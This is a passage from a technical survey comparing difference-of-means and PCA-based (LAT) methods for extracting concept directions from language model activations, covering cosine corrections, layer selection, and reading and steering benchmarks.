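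The cosine between directions computed from two separate halves of the tasks, using the same wording, was 0.9995. The cosine between directions from different wordings was 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task was enough to recover the direction for a given wording almost exactly. More tasks would have made each direction more precise but would not have brought the directions from different wordings closer together.

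This is another reason to give DoM and LAT the same texts. A cosine of 0.37 between a DoM vector from one prompt and a LAT vector from another could be due entirely to the difference in prompts. To claim that a direction represents a concept in general, a researcher should also use different wordings in the two halves.

### Correcting the cosine for noise

Split-half reliability makes it possible to estimate the cosine that two methods would have with unlimited data. Suppose the true DoM and LAT directions have a cosine of ρ, and the methods have split-half reliabilities of r_D and r_L. A DoM estimate has a cosine of about √r_D with its own true direction, and a LAT estimate about √r_L with its own. If their errors are independent, the observed cosine is approximately

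ρ √(r_D r_L)

The corrected cosine is the observed cosine divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if the reliability is 0.80 for DoM and 0.72 for LAT, and the observed cosine is 0.68, the corrected cosine is 0.68/√(0.80 × 0.72) = 0.90. Noise accounts for most of the gap between the observed cosine and 1, but an angle of about 26 degrees remains between the directions.

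The errors are independent only if the two methods use separate texts. The researcher should compare DoM from the first half of the texts with LAT from the second, then swap the halves and average the two cosines. If both methods use the same texts, an unusual pair can push both vectors in the same direction, so their cosine may be 0.95 even though each is unreliable. Correcting that value would give 1.25, which is impossible for a cosine.

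Said and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared directions from original texts with directions from texts that they had translated into English and back. They used a version of the formula for vectors estimated from the full sample, which first adjusts each reliability upwards:

g(r) = 2r/(1 + r)

This Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability to expect from twice as many pairs. Replacing n with 2n in the formula for cos(n) has exactly the same effect. If two sets of texts, A and X, share one true direction and have independent errors, the cosine to expect between them is √(g(r_A) g(r_X)).

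In all 15 comparisons with the back-translated texts, the cosine between the two directions exceeded the expected value. In one Hausa case, it was 0.926, compared with an expected 0.856. The back-translations came from the original sentences, so the two directions shared errors, and their close agreement was not independent confirmation.

Scherbakov and colleagues also used separate halves when they compared a concept with its nearest neighbour. This matters because different concepts can have very similar directions. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine between warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference was 0.943. After allowing for noise, they could still distinguish every concept from its nearest neighbour in all three models. Directions from two methods with a cosine of 0.94 may therefore be no more alike than the directions of two related but distinct concepts.

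The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low, because the denominator is small and uncertain. It is meaningless if one of the reliabilities is negative, which happened in one of the Yoruba tests. In such cases, collecting more pairs is better than correcting the cosine.

### The covariance-weighted cosine

The plain cosine gives every dimension equal weight. For reading a concept, however, a difference between two directions matters only if activations vary along it. The covariance-weighted cosine takes this into account. For directions a and b and activations with covariance Σ, it is

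cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Ying and colleagues call this the Mahalanobis cosine, although the Mahalanobis distance in statistics uses the inverse of Σ.

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the activations' projection scores on the two directions. An activation h has the scores a · h and b · h. Across all the activations, the covariance of the two scores is aᵀΣb, and their variances are aᵀΣa and bᵀΣb. The correlation coefficient is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, which is the formula for the weighted cosine. A researcher can therefore compute it by scoring the same texts with both directions, without constructing the matrix Σ.

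Consider four activations that vary widely in the first coordinate and little in the second. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular.

| Activation | Class | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | honest | 11 | 9 |
| (10, −1) | honest | 9 | 11 |
| (−10, 1) | dishonest | −9 | −11 |
| (−10, −1) | dishonest | −11 | −9 |

The plain cosine is 0. The two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1 and zero covariance, so the weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. Both directions separate the classes perfectly and give nearly the same scores.

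Conversely, two directions can have a high cosine but weakly correlated scores if one tilts slightly towards a dimension with a large variance. For example, if the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 100, the directions (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.31) have a cosine of 0.95, but their scores have a correlation of only about 0.29, because the second coordinate dominates the scores along the second direction. If that coordinate represents the text's topic, a LAT vector with a cosine of 0.95 to DoM could mostly detect topic.

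Ying and colleagues tested how well each measure predicts whether a classifier trained on one kind of truth works on another. They trained logistic regression on Llama-3.3-70B activations from separate datasets of, for example, empirical facts, logical inferences and facts from fiction. For each pair of datasets, they computed both cosines between the two classifiers' directions, using the second dataset's covariance as Σ in the weighted cosine, and measured the first classifier's AUROC on the second dataset. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95%, while the plain cosine explained as little as 1%.

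This success is partly to be expected, because each classifier separated the classes in its own dataset almost perfectly, so its scores there closely followed the labels. Any other direction whose scores correlate strongly with those scores must follow the labels too. Ying and colleagues leave a full theoretical explanation to future work. Their experiment compared classifiers, not DoM with LAT, but the weighted cosine equals the correlation of scores for any two directions.

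The result depends on which activations are used to compute Σ. When they include both classes, as in the experiment by Ying and colleagues, much of the correlation can come from the gap between the classes. In the example with four activations, the two scores have a correlation of 0.98 overall but −1 within each class. Among the honest texts, one direction gives scores of 11 and 9, while the other gives 9 and 11. A researcher who wants to know which of two honest texts is more honest therefore also needs the correlation within each class.

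The plain cosine is still relevant for steering. Adding a vector shifts the activation along every coordinate of that vector, including those that hardly vary in ordinary text, and the shift may affect later layers. Two directions that work equally well for reading a concept can therefore have different effects when used for steering.

### Comparing a direction with a subspace

A researcher may keep several principal components instead of one. This is useful when the two largest eigenvalues are almost equal, because the first component can then change from sample to sample while the plane spanned by the first two stays the same. The DoM direction may lie in this plane even if it is at a large angle to the first component.

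The cosine between a unit vector and a subspace is the length of the vector's projection onto that subspace. If DoM's unit vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the first two components are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 with the first component but 1 with the plane spanned by both.

Two subspaces have several such cosines, one for each principal angle. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of B are the same for the other, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of these angles.

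Agreement by chance increases with the dimension of the subspace. The typical cosine between a random direction and a random k-dimensional subspace is about √(k/d), where d is the dimension of the activations. For d = 4,096, this is 0.016 for one component and 0.049 for ten. If LAT does not centre the differences and keeps every component with a nonzero eigenvalue, the cosine between DoM and the LAT subspace is always 1, because DoM is an average of the difference vectors that span the subspace.

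## How closely do the two directions agree in real models, and how does the layer matter?

When DoM and LAT use the same matched pairs at the same layer, their directions are usually very close. In a comparison on six small models, the median cosine similarity was 0.99, although it fell below 0.90 in about one in eight cases. Changing the layer can alter the direction far more than changing the method. DoM directions from the first and last layers of one stretch had an average cosine similarity of 0.285.

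### The direct comparison

Henry compared the two methods on 17 concepts in Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B, OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The concepts ranged from negation and plurality to deception, urgency and threat severity. For each of the 102 combinations of concept and model, the procedure was:

1. Set aside some of the pairs as a fixed test set.
2. Fit DoM and LAT without centring to the same training pairs at the same layer.
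3. Compute the cosine between the two directions, and the AUROC of each on the test set.
4. Repeat with 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 training pairs, and at two different layers.

One layer was the peak, where the two classes are furthest apart relative to their spread. The other was the "handoff" layer, just after the stretch of layers around a peak. Henry registered the design before writing the LAT code.

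| Layer | Median cosine | DoM's average lead in AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 0.992 | 0.0071 | 0.0033 to 0.0111 |
| Peak | 0.993 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 to 0.0071 |

Both median cosines correspond to an angle of about 7 degrees. DoM had the higher average AUROC in all six models at both layers, but only slightly. A lead of 0.0071 means that out of 1,000 comparisons between a positive and a negative text, DoM gets about seven more right. Henry had decided in advance to treat the methods as practically equivalent if the average difference was below 0.01 and the confidence interval excluded a difference of 0.02 in either direction. The results at both layers met this standard.

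For a typical concept, a new sample of texts would probably change the DoM vector more than switching to LAT would. Henry's split-half test gave a mean cosine of 0.970 between DoM vectors from separate sets of about 125 pairs, in seven models that include three of the six here. With 200 pairs in each set, the split-half reliability formula predicts about 0.98, still below the cosine of 0.992 between the DoM and LAT vectors. DoM and LAT agree this closely partly because they use the same texts and so share the same sampling errors. Their agreement therefore does not show that either vector is that close to the direction it would reach with unlimited data.

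### Where the directions diverge

LAT did much worse in a minority of cases, which the medians don't show. Henry grouped the 204 points, from 102 combinations at two layers, by the cosine between the two directions.

| Cosine between DoM and LAT | Number of points | LAT's average deficit in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 111 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 67 | 0.025 |
| Below 0.90 | 26 | 0.139 |

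A deficit of 0.139 would lower an AUROC of 0.95, for example, to about 0.81. Across all 204 points, the rank correlation between the gap in AUROC and the agreement of the directions was 0.84. This fits the algebra of the two moments, in which LAT's direction diverges from DoM's when the pairs vary more in something else than they differ on average in the concept. The deficit also did not shrink with more training pairs, which is the sign of bias discussed earlier.

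However, the figures in the two tables don't fully match. Weighted by the number of points, the three deficits average about 0.028, roughly five times DoM's average lead in the first table. Even if the deficit were zero at all other points, the 26 points with the lowest cosines would bring the overall average to 0.018. The two sets of figures therefore can't be averages of the same quantity over the same points. The grouped results are good evidence that the gap grows as the directions diverge, but weaker evidence of its exact size.

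### What the comparison covers

The experiment used matched pairs and extracted one direction per concept, one layer at a time, conditions that Henry calls DoM's "home ground". Agreement could be considerably lower with the random pairs that Zou and colleagues also allow.

Fourteen language models from five companies wrote the texts, which are paragraphs of about 150 to 350 tokens. Henry kept a pair only if all the models that contributed to it agreed on the label. Language models may express a concept more uniformly than people do, which would make the average difference larger relative to the variation between pairs. Henry specified a test on texts written by people but did not run it. A check by 31 human raters showed that the negative texts for moral valence, causation and deception often expressed the opposite of the concept instead of its absence. The directions for those concepts therefore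 run between two poles, such as morally good and morally bad.

Henry gave the models the plain paragraphs, without an instruction or a question about the concept, and recorded the activation at the last token. The comparison therefore tests PCA on differences as an estimator, but not the full LAT procedure, in which a template directs the model's attention to the concept. The six models have between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and none is a chat model, whereas Zou and colleagues use chat models for functions such as honesty.

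The 102 combinations are also not independent, because the same texts are used for every model and all 17 concepts in a model depend on the same weights. The consistency across six models is therefore more informative than the number of combinations, but six is still a small number of models. The results apply only to LAT without centring and are weak evidence about centred versions, such as the default in *repeng*.

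Henry ran the comparison because the first version of the paper, from May 2026, claimed that its method was better than PCA on pair differences, although he had never measured this. The second version, from August 2026, withdraws the claim and reports the experiment. It calls PCA on pair differences "delta-PCA", but *The Concept Allocation Zone*, also by Henry, uses that name for PCA on the change in an activation from one layer to the next, so results for the two are not comparable.

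### Other measured agreements

When a paper compares DoM with "PCA", the PCA method is not always LAT. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) used toy movie reviews to find a sentiment direction at each layer of a language model with five methods: DoM, K-means, logistic regression, PCA, and distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by swapping activations between texts and measuring the effect on the model's output.

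The PCA in that study used the activations themselves rather than the differences within pairs, so it corresponds to LAT with random pairs. A cosine between its DoM and PCA directions would not be comparable with Henry's figures, which come from matched pairs.

Other studies compare DoM with logistic regression instead of PCA. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for a direction in Qwen3-0.6B that separates reasoning problems from factual questions, using 200 maths problems and 200 trivia-style questions with similar length distributions. The cosine between the DoM direction and the logistic regression weights averaged 0.85 over the model's 28 layers. The cosine was about 0.99 at layer 1, fell to around 0.73–0.75 near layer 15, and rose to 0.85–0.89 in the later layers.

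Near layer 15, the two directions were more than 40 degrees apart, but both still separated the two groups almost perfectly, so AUROC can't be used to tell which one the model uses. A classifier that used only word frequencies also separated the groups, with an AUROC of 0.991, so both directions may mostly represent the difference between mathematical and trivia language.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) computed cosines between five directions for each of three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The behaviours were deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Two directions came from DoM and two from logistic regression, with each method used once on the last token and once on an average over tokens. The fifth came from a version of logistic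 regression that learns how much weight to give each token.

None of the five directions comes from PCA, so their cosines do not measure agreement between DoM and LAT. Only two of the ten cosines for each behaviour compare DoM with logistic regression on the same tokens, and the other eight compare directions that weight the tokens differently. Even on the same tokens, the two methods performed differently. With last-token activations, the DoM direction for deception had an AUROC of 0.959 on a separate set of 54 honest and deceptive replies, while the logistic regression direction had 0.818.

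Comparisons like this also require both vectors to use the same coordinates. Bajwa and Poesio fitted logistic regression to activations scaled to equal variance in every coordinate. Each of the resulting weights must be divided by its coordinate's original standard deviation before the weight vector's cosine with an ordinary DoM vector has a clear meaning. The same applies to LAT if PCA runs on standardised activations and DoM does not.

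Of these studies, only Henry's measures the agreement between DoM and PCA on pair differences. In Nabi's results, the cosine was highest at layer 1, so a measurement from that layer may overstate how well two methods agree deeper in the network.

### Choosing a layer by validation accuracy

A common way to choose a layer is to fit a direction at every layer and keep the layer whose direction best classifies texts outside the training data. For each behaviour, Bajwa and Poesio divided the training examples into five parts, keeping both members of a pair together. At each of the 32 layers, they fitted DoM on four parts and measured its AUROC on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part once. They then chose the layer with the highest average AUROC, taking the earliest if several tied.

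This procedure selected layer 12 for deception, layer 20 for high stakes (AUROC 0.949) and layer 19 for sycophancy (AUROC 0.940). For deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and layers 12 and 13 were exactly tied at 1.000. Slightly different data or another tie-breaking rule could have selected a different layer, and so a noticeably different direction.

They chose the steering layers separately, by adding the DoM direction at each layer and measuring how much this changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a transcript showed the behaviour. They then took the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect, which were layers 11–15 for deception and 6–10 for high stakes and sycophancy. The last steering layer is ten layers before the reading layer for high stakes and nine before it for sycophancy. The reading and steering vectors can therefore differ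 even if the same method produced both.

Bajwa and Poesio based both choices on DoM's results, and they acknowledge that this gives DoM a mild advantage over logistic regression. Choosing the layer by DoM's score alone would bias a comparison with LAT in the same way. Using each method's own best layer would avoid the bias, but the cosine would then also reflect the difference between the layers. Henry avoids this by testing both methods at both layers.

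### Choosing a layer by class separation

The other common approach is to choose the layer where the class averages are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. At layer l, Henry measures this separation as

S(l) = ‖m⁺ − m⁻‖ / √(½(tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻))

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the class averages at that layer, and Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariances within the classes. The numerator is the length of the DoM vector. The denominator is needed because activations spread more widely at some layers than at others, so the distance between the averages is not comparable across layers.

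In the first DoM example, μ was (4, 4) and each coordinate had a variance of 1 within each class, so the separation was 5.66/√2 = 4. When the topic stretched the first coordinate, that coordinate's variance rose to 36 and the separation fell to 5.66/√37 = 0.93.

Henry points out that S(l) differs from the criterion that linear discriminant analysis (LDA) maximises. It depends on the total variance, but not on how much of it lies along the direction that separates the classes. A layer with a variance of 18.5 in both coordinates would have the same separation as the stretched example, 0.93. But the best linear classifier would be about 74% accurate there, compared with 98% in the stretched example, where LDA can avoid the noisy coordinate. The layer where S(l) peaks is therefore not always the one with the most linearly accessible information.

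Separation is more closely related to the reliability of DoM. If positive and negative examples are drawn independently, the covariance of their differences is twice the average within-class covariance. The constant c that determines DoM's split-half reliability is then

c = tr(C)/‖μ‖² = 2/S(l)²

With independent pairs, DoM therefore needs the fewest examples at the peak layer, and halving the separation quadruples the number of pairs needed. With matched pairs, DoM needs fewer than this formula implies.

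For many concepts, separation peaks at more than one layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the separation for temporal order (whether a text describes events in sequence) peaks at layers 4 and 12. Projecting out the concept direction reduced separation by 46.5% in the region around the earlier peak and by 77.5% around the later one. Henry divides the network at the lowest points between peaks and calls each stretch of layers a Concept Allocation Zone. Across 29 models, concepts had an average of 2.21 zones. Choosing only the highest peak discards the others, and if two peaks are nearly equal, a small change in the texts could move the "best layer" from one to the other.

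The exact boundaries are unstable too. When Henry selected the handoff layer twice, using separate halves of the pairs, the two choices matched in only 55.2% of 134 cases.

### How far the direction turns across depth

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the DoM vector at one layer equals the vector at the layer before plus the average difference that the new layer contributes:

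μ(l) = μ(l−1) + [average output of layer l for positives − average output for negatives]

The difference-of-means vector μ keeps its direction across layers only if what later layers add to it is zero or lies along it. Suppose μ is (2, 0) at an early layer and later layers add (0, 7). The new vector is (2, 7), and its cosine with the old one is 0.27. The original difference of 2 along the first coordinate remains, so the early direction can still carry information about the concept even when the cosine between layers is low.

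Henry measured how much the DoM direction turns across each region in real models by taking the absolute cosine between the directions at the region's first and last layers. The data covered 17 concepts in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a total of 493 concept–model pairs.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean cosine between entry and exit | 0.285 |
| Median | 0.292 |
| Share of pairs below 0.5 | 91.5% |
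| Share of pairs below 0.1 | 15.4% |
| Lowest average for a model | 0.103 (GPT-2) |
| Highest average for a model | 0.489 (Qwen2.5-3B) |

A cosine of 0.285 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Much of the turn can happen between one layer and the next. Where the direction turned fastest within a region, the average cosine between neighbouring layers was about 0.62.

Sampling error accounts for some of the turn, but probably not most of it. If the direction did not turn, the cosine would equal DoM's split-half reliability, which was about 0.970 at the peak layer in most of the models where Henry measured it. DoM is likely to be less reliable at the start of a region, where the classes are less separated, so the right baseline is probably somewhat lower.

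The average also depends on how Henry divides the network into regions. The direction has more room to turn in a wider region, and the correlation between a region's width and its entry-to-exit cosine was −0.53. The largest turn in a single step barely depends on region width (a correlation of −0.07), so it is more robust evidence that the direction changes.

Further training can also change a concept's direction. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that had undergone reinforcement learning on maths problems. The cosine between the two versions' DoM directions at the same layer averaged 0.453. It was high in the earliest layers and reached a minimum of 0.173 around layer 15. A new classifier trained on the later version still had an AUROC of 1.00, so the information was still available along a different direction. Researchers may therefore need to re-estimate a direction for each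 new version of a model.

### Is a later layer better?

If the direction turns within a region and then settles, it might be better to take it after it has settled. The handoff layer is based on this idea. Henry takes the direction from the last layer of each region and applies it at the next layer. If a region extends to the end of the network, the handoff layer is the final layer.

To test this, Henry projected out the concept direction as the models ran, either at every region's handoff layer or at every region's peak, and measured how much class separation remained at the final layer. Projecting it out at the handoff layers left less separation, the better result, in 341 of the 493 concept–model pairs (69.2%).

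Another possible explanation for this result is that the handoff layer is never earlier than the peak layer, and removing a direction later leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the concept before the final measurement. Even an arbitrary late layer might therefore work better than the peak layer.

Henry's first control for depth was unfair in two ways, although it seemed to rule this out, with the handoff layers winning 94.5% of comparisons. It removed the direction at an average of 2.57 handoff layers but at only one control layer. It also matched that control layer to the shallowest handoff layer, so the control lay at an average of 36% of the network's depth, while the deepest handoff layer lay at 96%.

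The corrected control pairs each handoff layer with one other layer at about the same depth. The handoff layers outperformed their controls in 263 of 493 pairs (53.3%), which is statistically indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). Excluding four models with known measurement problems raised the figure to 61.2%. This remaining advantage was statistically significant in only one of eight analyses, which differed in which models were excluded and how the results were combined. Henry withdrew the claim that the handoff layer is a special place to intervene and now attributes most of its advantage over the peak to depth.

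The corrected control also has a weakness. No layer comes after the final one, so in 453 of the 493 pairs at least one control layer had to come from inside a region, often right next to the handoff layer. Neighbouring layers can have similar directions, so the result is good evidence that the exact layer matters little, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference whether the direction has settled.

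Neither layer gave clearly better reading accuracy. In the comparison of DoM with LAT, changing from the peak layer to the handoff layer changed the average AUROC by 0.0055 for DoM and by less than 0.0001 for LAT, and both confidence intervals included zero. So two layers can be almost equally good for reading a concept even when their directions differ.

### Why cosines from different layers should not be mixed

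In Henry's data, a DoM vector from the start of a region and a LAT vector from its end would have an expected cosine of only about 0.285, even if the two methods agreed perfectly at every layer. A difference of one layer can also matter. Where a region ended before the final layer, the DoM directions from its last layer and the next layer had an average cosine of only 0.828.

A cosine that compares the two methods should therefore use vectors from the same layer of the same version of the model. A study that covers several layers should report the cosine at each one, because an average such as Nabi's 0.85 can hide a range from 0.99 down to about 0.73. Averaging each method's vectors over layers before taking the cosine would be worse, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel and longer vectors have more influence on the average.

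## Which method reads and steers models better?

DoM usually reads concepts at least as accurately as LAT and steers models better, but the size of its lead depends on how a study builds LAT's pairs. Henry used matched pairs and found a gap of less than 0.01 in average AUROC. The gap was 0.23 in a 500-concept benchmark that paired activations at random. Trained classifiers often read more accurately than either method, although some steer poorly.

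### Reading 500 concepts from unmatched texts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared DoM, PCA, LAT and several other methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2, at two layers of each. Each concept is a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". GPT-4o mini wrote 72 positive examples per concept by working the concept into responses to everyday instructions. The 72 negative examples are Gemma's ordinary responses to other instructions, so the positive and negative examples are not matched in pairs. The test set has about 72 more texts per concept, including harder negatives that use a related word in a different sense.

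Every token of every text contributes an activation, and the methods use these activations differently.

| Method | Input | Use of labels |
|---|---|---|
| DoM | Average over positive tokens minus average over negative tokens | Both classes |
| PCA | Activations from positive texts, centred | Only to select the positive texts |
| LAT | Differences between randomly paired activations, each scaled to length 1 | None |
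| Linear probe | Logistic regression on individual tokens | Both classes |

The next table shows results averaged over the four layers. ReFT-r1 is a single direction that Wu and colleagues trained jointly for reading and steering. In the reading test, prompting meant asking a language model whether the concept was present, and in the steering test it meant instructing Gemma to include the concept.

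| Method | Reading (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| DoM | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

DoM, the probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied for reading, far ahead of LAT. But this test is close to the least favourable one for LAT. With random pairs, the concept contributes only half as much to the matrix that PCA analyses as it does with opposite-class pairs, and the paired texts share no content that subtraction could cancel. Using single tokens makes this worse, because most words in a paragraph that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge have nothing to do with bridges, and activations differ greatly from one word to the next. DoM averages this variation away over thousands of tokens, whereas PCA picks out the direction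 of greatest variation.

LAT's results also varied widely across the models' layers, from 0.572 at layer 20 of the larger model to 0.809 at layer 20 of the smaller one, while DoM's stayed between 0.921 and 0.955. LAT may have scored lower partly because some of its directions had the wrong sign. The benchmark's description of LAT includes no step for choosing between v and −v, and a direction that separates the texts perfectly but has the wrong sign gets an AUROC of 0. A few labelled examples per concept would fix any sign errors.

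DoM's lead over LAT grew when positive examples were rare, as most concepts are in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. They measured F1, a score that combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that are flagged. At layer 10 of the smaller model, DoM's F1 fell from 0.918 to 0.711 and LAT's from 0.778 to 0.183.

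A classifier using only word counts scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone is enough to solve most of this task. DoM's score of 0.942 is good evidence that it finds what distinguishes the two sets of texts, but weaker evidence that it would find an abstract concept such as honesty, which has no fixed vocabulary.

### Choosing the correct program

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) ran a more abstract test in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looking for a direction that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. They paired correct solutions to programming tasks with plausible attempts by a language model that failed the tasks' tests. To test a direction, they used it to score four candidate programs for a new task and checked whether the highest-scoring one was correct. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

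They tried 576 configurations, which combine:

- two methods, PCA on pair differences and mean difference (DoM);
- two places to read the activation, the last token or an average over the program;
- three prompts for fitting the direction and two for testing it;
- three sources of training pairs;
- two benchmarks, HumanEval and BigCodeBench;
- four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

DoM was the better method on both benchmarks. For every choice other than the method, the preferred option differed between the benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on HumanEval for three of the models, with a prompt that contained only the task and the program.

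| Model | PCA, last token | DoM, last token | PCA, average | DoM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 64.0% | 64.6% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen | 68.9% | 74.5% | 42.1% | 58.2% |
| OpenCoder | 65.5% | 65.4% | 51.6% | 63.7% |

With activations from the last token, the two methods scored nearly the same on two of the three models. With averaged activations, DoM scored 12 to 16 points higher. This may be because averaged activations reflect more of a program's length and style, which vary widely between pairs and can dominate the first principal component.

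Other choices often mattered more than the method. Ribeiro and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in accuracy among its sources. When the training pairs came from the same benchmark as the test, the choice between DoM and PCA accounted for 14% of the variation on BigCodeBench and 3% on HumanEval. On BigCodeBench, the combination of fitting and testing prompts accounted for 26%. On HumanEval, the choice of model accounted for 51%.

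They also built more closely matched pairs by putting one small bug into a correct program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. On new pairs like these, DoM reached 83.3% on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval, compared with 81.4% and 65.1% for PCA. The closer matching narrowed the gap on BigCodeBench to about 2 points, but DoM still led by more than 6 points on HumanEval.

The study's PCA centres the differences, which does harm if they all run from incorrect to correct but not if half are reversed. The paper does not specify the order. PCA's accuracy of 64% or more at the last token shows that its direction kept much of the signal, so either the order was mixed or the pairs varied strongly in how wrong the incorrect program was. Centring may explain part of DoM's lead, but it is unclear how much.

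### What each method loses

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a trade-off between PCA and DoM. PCA keeps only the direction of greatest variation, so it can lose correctness entirely if something else varies more between pairs. DoM keeps every average difference between the two classes, but it mixes correctness with any other property that differs systematically, such as length or formatting.

To illustrate both risks, suppose that correct programs exceed incorrect ones by an average of 2 units of correctness and 1 unit of length, so μ = (2, 1). The table gives the cosine between each method's direction and the pure correctness direction, (1, 0), for three amounts of variation between pairs.

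| Variance in correctness | Variance in length | DoM | PCA, not centred | PCA, centred, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | undefined |
| 1 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1 |

The DoM direction includes the same amount of length in every row. In the first row, PCA without centring includes just as much, so switching to PCA would not remove it. In the second row, length varies so much that the PCA direction mostly reflects length. The third row favours PCA because the correct program is always longer by the same amount while the difference in correctness varies, so length contributes little or nothing to the variation.

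Real pairs could resemble the third row if a template adds the same words to every positive text. But centring would then help only if the concept's strength also varied more than anything else. None of the comparisons above isolates this case.

### Comparison with trained classifiers

Logistic regression reads concepts more accurately than either method. On the same six models and 17 concepts that Henry used to compare DoM with PCA, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998 on held-out texts, while DoM had 0.965. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects DoM for the scatter within classes, had 0.997. Each classifier had 400 training examples, and both members of a pair were kept in the same split so that no classifier could train on a near-copy of a test text.

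The average hides how uneven the gap is. The median gap was only 0.008.

| DoM's AUROC | Combinations of concept and model | Average gain from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 54 | 0.002 |
| Below 0.95 | 22 | 0.119 |

The 22 hard combinations account for nearly four-fifths of the total gap. They are concentrated in four concepts: deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. Logistic regression did as well as usual or better on the last three, so a linear classifier could find the information in the activations. DoM missed it because the difference between the class averages points too far from the direction that best separates the classes.

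Logistic regression had no such lead in the 500-concept benchmark, where its AUROC was 0.940 and DoM's was 0.942. Henry's test texts are of the same kind as the training texts, whereas Wu and colleagues also tested on a type of negative example that was missing from training. Logistic regression fits its weights to whatever separates the training examples, which helps only if the same patterns hold in the test.

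More flexible classifiers can do better still. Beaglehole and colleagues tested recursive feature machines (RFMs), which find a direction in four steps:

1. Fit a nonlinear model f that predicts a text's label from the similarity of its activation to the training activations.
2. At each training example, compute the gradient ∇f, which is the direction in which a small change of the activation would raise the prediction most.
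3. Average the matrices ∇f ∇fᵀ over the examples, use the result to redefine similarity, and repeat.
4. Take the leading eigenvector of the final matrix as the concept direction.

The last step runs PCA on gradients instead of activation differences, without centring them, so it finds the direction the prediction is most sensitive to rather than the direction of greatest variation. The table compares LAT with logistic regression and RFMs on Llama-3.1-8B, using each method's best single layer.

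| Task | Measure | LAT | Logistic regression | RFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers (HaluEval) | Accuracy | 77.3% | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| Other hallucinations, using directions from the answers | Accuracy | 80.1% | 71.0% | 82.0% |
| Hallucinations in longer text (FAVA) | Accuracy | 54.5% | 57.8% | 63.9% |
| Harmful requests (AgentHarm) | F1 | 0.667 | 0.564 | 0.814 |
| Toxic messages (ToxicChat) | F1 | 0.160 | 0.609 | 0.566 |
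| Untruthful statements (TruthGen) | F1 | 0.850 | 0.872 | 0.881 |

RFMs beat LAT on all six tasks, while logistic regression beat it on only four. LAT's very low score on toxic messages may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a poor direction. Beaglehole and colleagues did not include DoM in these reading tests, so their results do not show how it compares with LAT.

### Accurate reading does not guarantee good steering

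The best method for reading can be a poor one for steering, as Zou and colleagues found with logistic regression in 2023. The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in the 500-concept benchmark, where the linear probe almost tied with DoM for reading but steered worse than LAT.

For the steering test, Wu and colleagues added each direction to Gemma's activations while the model answered ten general instructions. They tried 14 strengths for every method, chose the strength that worked best on five of the instructions and measured the result on the other five. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall.

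Every direction had a length of 1 and its own tuned strength, so the scores are a fairly clean comparison of the directions themselves. DoM's score was almost twice LAT's, but most of its lead came from the earlier of the two layers in each model. In the larger model, DoM scored 0.322 to LAT's 0.127 at layer 20, and 0.158 to LAT's 0.134 at layer 31. Both methods scored far below prompting, which averaged 0.894, so prompting is the better choice for someone who only wants a model to mention a subject.

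DoM and the trained classifiers ranked in the opposite order on a different task. Beaglehole and colleagues asked two models to rewrite Python programs, steered the models towards JavaScript, and had GPT-4o rate the results. Linear regression, logistic regression and RFMs all did better than DoM and PCA, and PCA produced no valid translations. For translation between human languages, all five methods worked about equally well. Beaglehole and colleagues also steered at every layer, which may suit different directions than steering at one layer does.

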